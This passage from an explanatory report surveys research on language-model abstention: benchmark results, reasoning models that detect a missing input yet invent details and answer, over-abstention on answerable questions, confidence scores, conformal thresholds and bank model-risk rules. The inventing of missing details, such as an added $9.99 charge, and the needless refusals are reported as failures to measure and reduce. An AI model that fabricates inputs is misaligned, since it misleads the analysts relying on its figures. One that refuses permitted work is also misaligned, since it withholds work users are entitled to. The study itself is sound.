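| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 71% | 43% |

The reported average fall of 24% matches the average of the two differences, 20 and 28 percentage points. As a proportion of the original rate, the fall is about 35%. Accuracy did not get worse, since the two reasoning models were among the three most accurate of the 20. On the ladder problem, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options and then answered 6√2 metres per second.

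Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is rewarding definite, correct answers during training, but their own evidence for this is weak. They also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stage that rewards correct answers lowered average abstention by only 1 to 2 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the questions it should have declined, as often as many ordinary models. Something else about how developers made the two weaker models may explain much of the 24 points.

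Kirichenko and colleagues also used a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to tell models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or contained a wrong assumption. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little loss of precision. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, but it is an easy improvement for a firm that writes its own instructions.

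### Whether newer models do better

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran three newer models on six of the AbstentionBench datasets. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Too little information about the people described | 100% | 84% | 96% |
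| Controversial | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Maths problems altered to be unsolvable | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Stale | 73% | 36% | 20% |

Models still had difficulty with maths problems that lacked information and questions with false premises. However, the samples were probably small. The percentages are consistent with 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset. If those totals are right, GPT-5.2's lead on the maths problems comes from three questions.

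The low scores on stale questions may not be a fault. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a question stale if its answer changed between October and December 2024, after their models' training data ended. A newer model may have learned the new answer, and if so, it should answer the question. Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's score to overconfidence, but if they kept the original labels, more recent training data could also explain it.

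Current methods can train a model to abstain on most of the unsolvable maths problems. Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in several ways that reward or teach abstention. Each version abstained on at least 93% of the unsolvable problems, though about a tenth of its abstentions were on solvable ones. The three large models never declined a solvable problem.

As for reasoning training, most later comparisons point in the same direction as the original finding:

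- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compares reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six open families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining, though this came from four of the six pairs.
- Liang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of unanswerable questions. R1 abstained less on all three, by 6, 8 and 22 points.
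- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions to robots, found that GPT 5.4 abstained less when it had more reasoning effort.
- *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test of questions about a robot's surroundings, found that reasoning slightly helped the smallest models and made larger ones worse.

The finding therefore holds for most of the open models tested. There is less evidence on closed models, and it is less consistent. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised o1's reasoning effort from low to medium, abstention on unanswerable science questions rose from 63% to 78%, but it fell to 60% at high effort. All the models in these comparisons are older than those that led AA-Omniscience in late 2026. A firm choosing among current models should test each one at the effort setting it plans to use.

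### Detecting the gap and answering anyway

The ladder example suggests that a reasoning model can detect a missing input and still give an answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They tested five open reasoning models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on 1,000 maths problems that another team had made unsolvable, for example by deleting key information or adding unrealistic conditions. They prompted the models not to introduce assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

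The models abstained on between 18% and 52% of the problems, and the newest and largest model did best. On 17% to 29% of the problems, the models invented the missing details and gave an answer. In one case, a model added a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the problem. On another 31% to 54%, the models were still reasoning when they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An analyst would notice this second kind of failure because no answer arrives. Studies that report only an abstention rate don't separate the two kinds, which makes these models look more prone to invention than they are.

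Liu and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had detected the problem before they failed. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. The models said "I don't know" at some point in 19% to 47% of the cases that ended with an invented answer and in 53% to 85% of the cases that ran out of tokens, depending on the model.

They also asked the models at each point to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and got a correct explanation for 81% to 99% of problems. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the request reveals that the problem is unanswerable. A model that would not have noticed a gap on its own might find one when told it exists.

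The best evidence comes from the models' internal activations. Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, the probe could tell them apart with more than 80% accuracy for most of the models. So the activations contain information about whether a problem is solvable, even when the final answer does not reflect it. This does not establish the title's claim that the models "err knowingly", because a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the model's answer, and it might partly rely on odd wording in the altered problems.

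Their remedy uses the probe at the end of each stretch of reasoning to estimate the chance that the problem is unsolvable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction to make no assumptions and to say "I don't know" if anything is missing, then ends the reasoning. On a separate set of problems, this raised abstention from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by 1 to 2 points.

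The inserted instruction was essential. When Liu and colleagues only cut the reasoning short, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30% of the unsolvable problems, up from 17% with no intervention. Adding the instruction lowered the figure to 12%. Developers who shorten reasoning to save money may therefore turn some failures to answer into false answers. The full remedy also requires access to a model's activations, so a bank that uses a closed model over the internet could not apply it.

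Training can have a similar effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* reports that models typically mention the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Rewarding models for stopping soon after that point raised abstention by 15 to 18 points, shortened the reasoning by 44%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points.

### Asking for the right thing

Naming the missing item is a separate skill from declining to answer. Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that defines x and then asks for x² + y. A model could abstain because y is undefined, or it could abstain and ask about something irrelevant. Most abstention tests would count both replies as successes.

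Liang and colleagues built their training around this difference. On an unanswerable question, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable question, it received 1 for the right answer and −1 for abstaining. The resulting model, Abstain-R1, has 3 billion parameters. The table compares it with other models on about 2,900 questions. "Five examples" means the prompt included five sample questions with good replies, and one of those questions was unanswerable.

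| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and named what was missing | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, five examples | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
| Abstain-R1 (trained from Qwen2.5 3B) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 2.3% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, five examples | 45.9% | 36.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9% | 30.7% | 11.5% |
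| Qwen2.5 32B, five examples | 66.2% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 50.1% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 8.5% |

Qwen2.5 7B abstained on almost half the unanswerable questions but hardly ever explained why. With five examples in its prompt, it abstained about as often but named the missing item in most of those cases. So it could already identify what was missing, and the examples led it to say so. A firm might get much of the benefit of special training by adding a few good examples to its prompt.

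Abstain-R1's own results should be discounted somewhat because its training questions came from the same datasets as the test. On two tests from other sources, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions was only 9 and 10 points higher than its base model's, compared with 59 points higher on this test. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the reference explanations for both the training and the test, which may favour Abstain-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 itself.

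Liu and colleagues measured the same skill on their own problems. Qwen3-14B abstained on 54% of them and gave the correct reason on 48%. So when the larger models abstain, they usually give the correct reason.

Naming the missing item does little good if the model has already acted. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* tests whether models abstain, using 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions. When the image did not contain the object named in the instruction, six leading models abstained 41% of the time on average. When the instruction could refer to more than one object, they abstained only 2.6% of the time. The same could happen in finance if a filing contains both reported and adjusted operating income. A model that picks one without asking will produce a margin that looks normal.

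These tests also stop after one reply, so they can't show whether the model would use the information it asked for. An evaluator can cover all of this with a single removed input. Suppose a filing gives revenue of $840 million, cost of sales of $504 million and operating expenses of $217 million. Operating income is 840 − 504 − 217 = $119 million, so the margin is 14.2%. The evaluator deletes the operating expenses and asks for the margin. Under Liang and colleagues' scoring, the possible replies would earn the following:

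| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "40%" (the gross margin, which leaves out operating expenses) | 0 |
| "About 15%, assuming operating expenses are a quarter of revenue" | 0 |
| "I can't calculate this" | 0.3 |
| "I can't calculate this without the tax rate" | 0.3 |
| "I can't calculate this without operating expenses" | 1 |

The evaluator then supplies the missing figure but changes it to $301 million, which makes operating income $35 million and the margin 4.2%. A model that still answers 14% has not used the new figure, perhaps because it memorized the real filing. If the evaluator had supplied the original $217 million, this failure would have looked like a correct answer.

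### Objections

Some labels are open to dispute. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one dataset because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without the missing text. In the example above, the margin could still be calculated if the filing listed operating income by division on another page. People also disagree with such labels. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* includes an experiment in which 83 participants were better at recognising answerable maths questions than unanswerable ones. Those who answered an unanswerable question had often made an assumption. For example, a person asked who the prime minister is might name the one in their own country, which is reasonable in conversation but would count as a failure in AbstentionBench. Labels for calculations are less open to dispute because an evaluator can check whether the remaining figures determine the answer.

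Over-abstention is another concern. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* notes that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable, so it does not account for problems that are too hard for a particular model. Even so, over-abstention was rare among the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. The risk grows when developers train for abstention. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, their model abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions but also on 36% of answerable ones.

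Even a moderate rate of over-abstention can be a nuisance in practice, because unanswerable questions make up a much larger share of tests than of the questions most people ask. Suppose 50 of an analyst's 1,000 questions lack an input needed to answer them. At the rates in the table, Abstain-R1 would correctly decline 34 of those 50, but it would also decline 194 of the other 950. Its precision, the share of its abstentions that are correct, would be only 15%. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, its precision would be 77%. Before relying on a precision figure, a firm should estimate how often its own questions lack an input.

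Another objection is that the wording of a test can produce abstention by itself. Some multiple-choice tests include "I don't know" among the options, which signals that abstaining is allowed. Liang and colleagues removed that option from one test because including it made every question formally answerable. The five examples in their own prompts also raised Qwen2.5 3B's abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%.

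Pairing answerable questions with unanswerable ones helps to separate a real improvement from a general increase in caution. If a prompt only made a model more cautious, abstention would rise about equally on both kinds of question. For Qwen2.5 3B it rose by 50 points on unanswerable questions and by 4 on answerable ones, so the examples improved its judgement. Abstain-R1 looks less impressive by the same comparison, because the gap between its two abstention rates is 48 points, compared with 45 for the untrained Qwen2.5 32B and 51 for that model with five examples. Evaluators should still run the test without a hint, since analysts rarely remind a model that a page might be missing.

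The wording of an altered question can also reveal that it is unanswerable. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* reports that models trained to abstain on questions about images scored almost the same when the researchers removed the images. The models had learned which wordings tend to go with unanswerable questions. Deleting all the background from a maths problem may leave a similar clue, because the remaining question refers to something the problem never introduced, such as a ladder. Removing a single number from an otherwise complete problem is a harder and fairer test.

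*EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention between AI agents, adds that artificially altered questions may not resemble real requests. Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting from real requests that went wrong, for example because a file was incomplete or covered the wrong year, and pairing each one with a corrected version. A later section describes similar tests that use financial documents.

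## The case for setting the confidence threshold outside the model

Stating a penalty and testing with unanswerable questions both leave the model to decide when to abstain. Under the third view, separate software decides by comparing a confidence score for the model's answer with a threshold. If the score is high enough, the software uses the answer. Otherwise, it withholds it and passes the question to a person or another tool.

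Setting the threshold outside the model lets the deployer control the trade-off between errors and coverage. A bank could set it at 50% for first drafts and 90% for published valuations without changing the model or the prompt. If the answers and scores stay the same, raising the threshold will never raise coverage, whereas a model may not respond to a higher penalty in its prompt. The software can also withhold low-scoring answers from a model that never says "I don't know". These advantages depend on how good the confidence score is.

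### Sources of confidence scores

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The confidence score that takes the least compute combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product, 0.36, is the probability of that exact answer. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. Its inverse, 1.41, is the answer's perplexity, so lower perplexity means more confidence. However, a model may spread its probability over several ways of wording the same fact, which lowers the score for each wording even when their combined probability is high.

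*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. The prompt gives the question and the model's proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, these scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration. On short answers, the model's judgments also improved when the prompt included several of its own attempts at the question.

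A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Wen and colleagues report that these percentages tend to be too high. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the answering model's own confidence and warns that its thresholds are not literal probabilities, so a threshold of 80% may not mean that 80% of the accepted answers are right.

The software can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers give the same figure, the score is 70%. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested is a two-sample version of this method, in which the model abstains if its two answers differ.

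### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is difficult when the same answer can have different wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and had another model, GPT-3.5, judge whether each answer implied the other in the context of the question. Answers that implied each other went into the same group. They then calculated

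semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c and the sum covers all the groups. The standard version works out P(c) from token probabilities. A "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers, and it performed about as well.

For example, suppose a model gives these five answers when asked for a small firm's 1987 revenue:

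- "$12 million"
- "Revenue was $12m"
- "The firm took in 12 million dollars"
- "$15 million"
- "$9 million"

The first three answers mean the same thing, so the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, 0.50 if four did, and ln 5, or 1.61, if all five had different meanings. Software that compared only the wording would also get 1.61, because no two answers match exactly. A threshold of 0.6 would accept an answer that four of five samples support and withhold one that only three support. It would withhold the latter even if the other two samples agreed with each other, because the entropy would still be 0.67.

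The grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and overestimated the uncertainty. The same could happen with "14%" and "14.2%". A finance team could avoid this by rounding all figures to the same precision before grouping them.

The table summarises what each score requires. It includes probes, the simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

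| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the two options | One short call |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement between samples | Text only | One or more further answers |
| Semantic entropy, discrete version | Text only | About ten further answers, plus calls to group them |
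| Probe | Internal activations, plus labelled answers for training | Almost none |

### Measuring the quality of a score

Researchers use three main measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/M) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

M is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better. Giving every answer 50% confidence results in a score of 0.25.

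Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / M) × |a_b − c_b|.

Group b has n_b answers. A share a_b of them are right, and their average confidence is c_b. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5.

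The table applies these measures to three models. The first two are the calibrated models from the first section, each of which would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. The third ranks its answers in the same order as the second, but its confidence is inflated. The second and third models are right on 45 of their 50 more confident answers and 15 of the other 50.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
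|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% to one half, 30% to the other | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% to one half, 60% to the other | 0.195 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The second model's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs and ties in 750. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) ÷ 2,400 = 0.81. The third model has the same AUROC but would do worse with a threshold of 50%. The software would accept all 100 of its answers, for a net score of 20, but only 50 of the second model's, for a net score of 40.

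Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy without grouping. Those models are now old, and semantic entropy does not always score highest. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, tested a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, on six datasets. Perplexity averaged 0.66, semantic entropy 0.63 and P(True) 0.58.

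The averages combine very different results across datasets. Semantic entropy scored 0.75 on science questions but 0.44 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A score below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to get more confidence than right ones. P(True) did best of the three measures on TruthfulQA, at 0.70, but no better than chance on questions from Google searches. A firm therefore needs to test each measure on its own questions.

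### Turning a score into a probability

If a score ranks answers well but has the wrong scale, labelled cases can correct the scale. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe a standard way to do this for P(True). Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every option a raw number. Let z be the number for "true" minus the number for "false". Then

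raw P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

recalibrated P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

The developer collects answers labelled right or wrong and finds the a and b that best fit those labels. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −1. An answer with z = 3 has a raw score of 95% but a recalibrated score of 62%, so a threshold of 75% would now exclude it. To pass, an answer would need a raw score of about 98.5%.

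Sometimes one adjustment works across tasks. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but dividing its raw numbers by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. For a true-or-false question, this is the same as setting a to 0.4 and b to 0.

This recalibration keeps the answers in the same order as long as a is positive, so improving AUROC requires a better score. Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, an open model, to test how much a better score could help. Their baseline was P(True) recalibrated on 500 labelled questions. They compared it with a "selector", a copy of the model with a small add-on trained on 8,000 labelled answers to predict whether an answer was right. They tested both on the same answers to 2,000 trivia questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

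The baseline accepted answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector accepted answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. For every 100 questions, each let through about 4.5 wrong answers, but the selector let through about 26 right answers to the baseline's 16. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to abstain, and found no consistent gain. That supports making the decision to abstain outside the model, but only weakly, because this training used just 504 questions.

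### Thresholds with a guarantee

A recalibrated probability is still an estimate and doesn't guarantee a limit on how many wrong answers get through. Conformal abstention provides that guarantee by using labelled calibration cases to set the threshold.

Xu and colleagues start with a guarantee about coverage. They rank the calibration cases by uncertainty and place the threshold at a chosen position in the ranking. With nine cases and a target coverage of 60%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest uncertainty score. If a new question is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere from first to tenth when ranked with those nine, so it has a 6-in-10 chance of being at or below the threshold.

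They then derive a minimum for selective accuracy from the relation

selective accuracy = share of right answers accepted × overall accuracy ÷ coverage.

If a model is right 70% of the time, and a threshold accepts 60% of its answers (the coverage), including 80% of the right ones, selective accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ 0.6 = 93%. The guaranteed minimum is calculated from cautious estimates of coverage and of the share of right answers accepted. However, the derivation treats accuracy on the calibration cases as the exact accuracy on new ones, so the minimum is less reliable when there are few calibration cases. Even with a guarantee, many accepted answers can be wrong. Using a score based on the model's internal activations, Xu and colleagues reached an average selective accuracy of 75%.

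A bank is more likely to want a limit on errors. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set the threshold from such a limit. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted calibration answers, n, and the wrong ones among them, w. They then add a safety margin to the observed error rate:

upper bound = w/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n).

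The margin shrinks as n grows. Here γ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low for one threshold. With K candidate thresholds and an accepted overall chance of failure δ, γ is δ/K. The software chooses the loosest threshold whose upper bound is within the limit.

Suppose a bank labels 1,000 answers and wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. It tries three thresholds, so γ is 0.05 ÷ 3.

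| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 9.2% | Yes |
| Medium | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 9.8% | Yes |
| Loose | 800 | 64 | 8.0% | 13.1% | No |

The software chooses the medium threshold, which gives 60% coverage. The loose threshold had an observed error rate of 8%, but that could have been luck. If the bank repeated this exercise many times with fresh labelled answers, at least 95% of the time it would either find no acceptable threshold or choose one with a true error rate of 10% or less.

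The guarantee requires the calibration cases and new cases to be "exchangeable", meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. If the bank labels questions about large American companies and then asks about small foreign ones, the calibration cases no longer indicate how often the accepted answers will be wrong.

The guarantee also covers only the overall mix of questions. Suppose the software accepts 900 answers about revenue, of which 1% are wrong, and 100 about margins, of which 30% are wrong. The overall error rate is 3.9%, which would satisfy a 5% limit, but an analyst who works mainly on margins would see an error rate well above 5%.

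Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten samples per question. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The table gives the results on trivia questions with a 5% limit. It uses a second, exact formula for the upper bound, which is usually tighter.

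| Model | Error rate with no threshold | Splits with no acceptable threshold | Error rate among accepted answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0 | 4.0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 4.2% | 72% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 0 | 3.7% | 57% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 0 | 3.9% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 4 | 3.7% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 | 3.8% | 24% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 | 5.7% | 30% |

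Six of the seven models stayed under 5%. Vicuna 7B's figures come from the only split that produced a threshold. Llama 3.1 8B had higher coverage than Qwen2.5 14B despite starting with more errors, so semantic entropy must have separated its right and wrong answers better. With the simpler formula above, six of the seven models had no acceptable threshold in any split.

The guarantee does not strictly cover these experiments, because the proof uses δ/K for each threshold, but the experiments used the full δ while scanning every observed score. This difference can change the outcome. In the bank example, the exact formula would accept the loose threshold with γ at 0.05 but not at 0.05/3.

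The labels were also lenient. An answer to a trivia question counted as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. A sentence giving operating income as $119 million could pass as similar to one giving it as $191 million, and the error would not count under the guarantee. For financial work, the labels should come from comparing the figures.

### Errors that every sample repeats

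Semantic entropy detects answers that vary across samples. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, for example because its training data contained the error. Suppose a company restated its 2023 revenue, but the model learned the original figure. Ten samples might all give the original figure, and the entropy would then be zero.

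Missing data can have the same effect. If a filing leaves out operating expenses and the model reports the gross margin every time, the samples all agree. Wen and colleagues note that confidence is a poor guide to whether a question can be answered. Even with a confidence threshold, the model needs to be tested on inputs with missing data.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how much these repeated errors matter. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and medical questions. Many of the Qwen model's trivia answers, both right and wrong, had almost no semantic entropy, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score.

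This matters most when the limit on errors is strict. On one set of biomedical questions, filtering by entropy scores could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Thresholds that met a strict limit on the calibration questions produced error rates well above that limit on new questions. The researchers had added no safety margin, which probably made the overshoot worse.

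To fix this, they combined entropy with a probe trained to predict whether an answer would be right. On trivia, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama (0.88 to 0.81) but a lower one for Qwen (0.84 to 0.89). The two scores were only moderately correlated, so each caught errors that the other missed. Combining them improved most results, but not reliably on the hardest medical questions, where the models were wrong most often. The combined method also needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations.

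### When the questions or the model change

A score calibrated on one kind of question may be badly wrong on another. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier on trivia to predict whether a model would know the answer to a question. Its Brier score was 0.15 on trivia but 0.43 on a test of completing story passages, which is worse than predicting 50% every time. When the training included story passages and other tasks, the Brier score on that test fell to 0.11.

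Recent work also has trouble transferring thresholds to new questions. Terven and colleagues moved their selector from trivia to questions from Google searches without recalibrating it, and it scored lower than a system that always abstains. Moon (2026) found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that an external threshold beat a prompt offering abstention at 50%, but fell behind it at 75% after being moved to different questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* lists the transfer of thresholds between datasets and subjects as unresolved.

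Farquhar and colleagues found semantic entropy more robust to new subjects than a trained classifier, partly because it isn't trained on labelled examples. But choosing a threshold that limits errors still requires labels, and the same entropy may correspond to a different error rate on a new kind of question.

The model can change too. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* warns that a provider may alter a hosted model without changing its name, and Dong and Shinnou's guarantee assumes that the model stays fixed. A firm should therefore recalibrate whenever the model, the prompt or the type of document changes, and keep labelling a random sample of accepted answers to detect unannounced changes.

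### The cost of labels

The number of labels needed depends on the error limit and the formula. To certify an error rate of 5% or less with 95% confidence at a single threshold, Dong and Shinnou's exact formula requires at least 59 accepted answers, all of them correct. Their simpler formula requires 600. Any errors or additional thresholds tested raise these numbers. A firm that wants separate guarantees for revenue, margins and debt needs enough labels for each.

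Analysts' corrections to earlier drafts could supply some of these labels. But analysts are more likely to check figures that look wrong, so their corrections are not a random sample. Someone would also have to check figures that nobody had questioned.

If no threshold meets the limit, more labels may help by shrinking the safety margin. But if the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones, more labels cannot help, and the firm needs a better model or score, or has to accept more errors.

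### Closed models and small models

Providers of closed models often hide token probabilities and internal activations, which rules out probes and the usual form of P(True). Wen and colleagues describe a workaround that uses probabilities from an open model instead. The other options are to ask the closed model to state its confidence as a percentage or to sample its answers repeatedly.

Farquhar and colleagues used discrete semantic entropy on GPT-4, whose probabilities were hidden. They had it write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 factual claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured how well these agreed with the original claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The same process could be applied to a financial report, but one with 50 figures would need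 150 extra answers, even at one question per figure.

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a check for small models that uses less compute. The software asks a multiple-choice question once unchanged and once with "I don't know" as an additional option. It accepts the answer if the model chooses the same one both times and abstains otherwise. This takes two calls and needs only the model's text.

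The software was tested on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four datasets. On average, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 40% to 20%, but the software also withheld right answers to 9% of the questions. Using the software is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

The models seldom chose "I don't know". On one dataset, the Qwen model switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" twice and to another option 21 times. Checking whether the model's answer changed therefore caught far more errors than relying on it to choose "I don't know". The check still worked after the researchers trained two of the models further on the datasets, which made those models more confident and token entropy less informative.

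The check helped most where the models were weakest. It didn't help the Qwen model on common-sense questions, which the model already got right about 85% of the time. The researchers did not test larger models, models that reason before answering, or questions without answer options. Most questions about company filings have none, so a finance team would have to adapt the check, for example by asking the question again in different words and comparing the two figures.

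## The case for controls around the whole system

Even a threshold that works lets some errors through. In Dong and Shinnou's trivia experiments, about 4% of the accepted answers were wrong. At that rate, a valuation with 50 figures would contain two wrong ones on average. Bank supervisors and risk managers expect some errors from any model, however well it performs in tests. They therefore focus on the institution: what it lets the model do, who checks the output, who is responsible for mistakes, and how anyone would notice if errors became more common.

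*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which prevents failures, from oversight, which detects and remedies them. Holding back a figure until an analyst approves it is control, while checking a sample of last month's figures is oversight. Supervising a system in real time is often infeasible, so a firm has to decide which errors it can correct later. For example, a bank can fix a wrong margin in a first draft, but it can't easily take back a loan.

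*Super Intelligence* (2026) also puts consequences first. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued this framework to its examiners on November 4. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The OCC suggests that a bank could tighten its controls as the potential harm from a failure rises, even if the technology is simple. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. The same model may therefore need strict controls in one job and few in another, and an abstention score cannot show how strict the controls should be for a given job.

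### Rules in the United States

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how US banks should manage their models. It asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge the model's design and check its results. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

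SR 26-2 does not cover AI agents or generative AI, which includes language models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

The guidance's definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and most rule-based software. Suppose a bank uses a language model to extract operating income from a filing and a spreadsheet formula to calculate the margin. Neither step falls under the guidance, although an error in either would produce a wrong margin.

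The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks still have to manage the risk. In April, the agencies also planned a formal request for information on how banks use generative AI and agents. Such a request imposes no new rules but helps agencies decide whether to act (The Daily Record, 2026).

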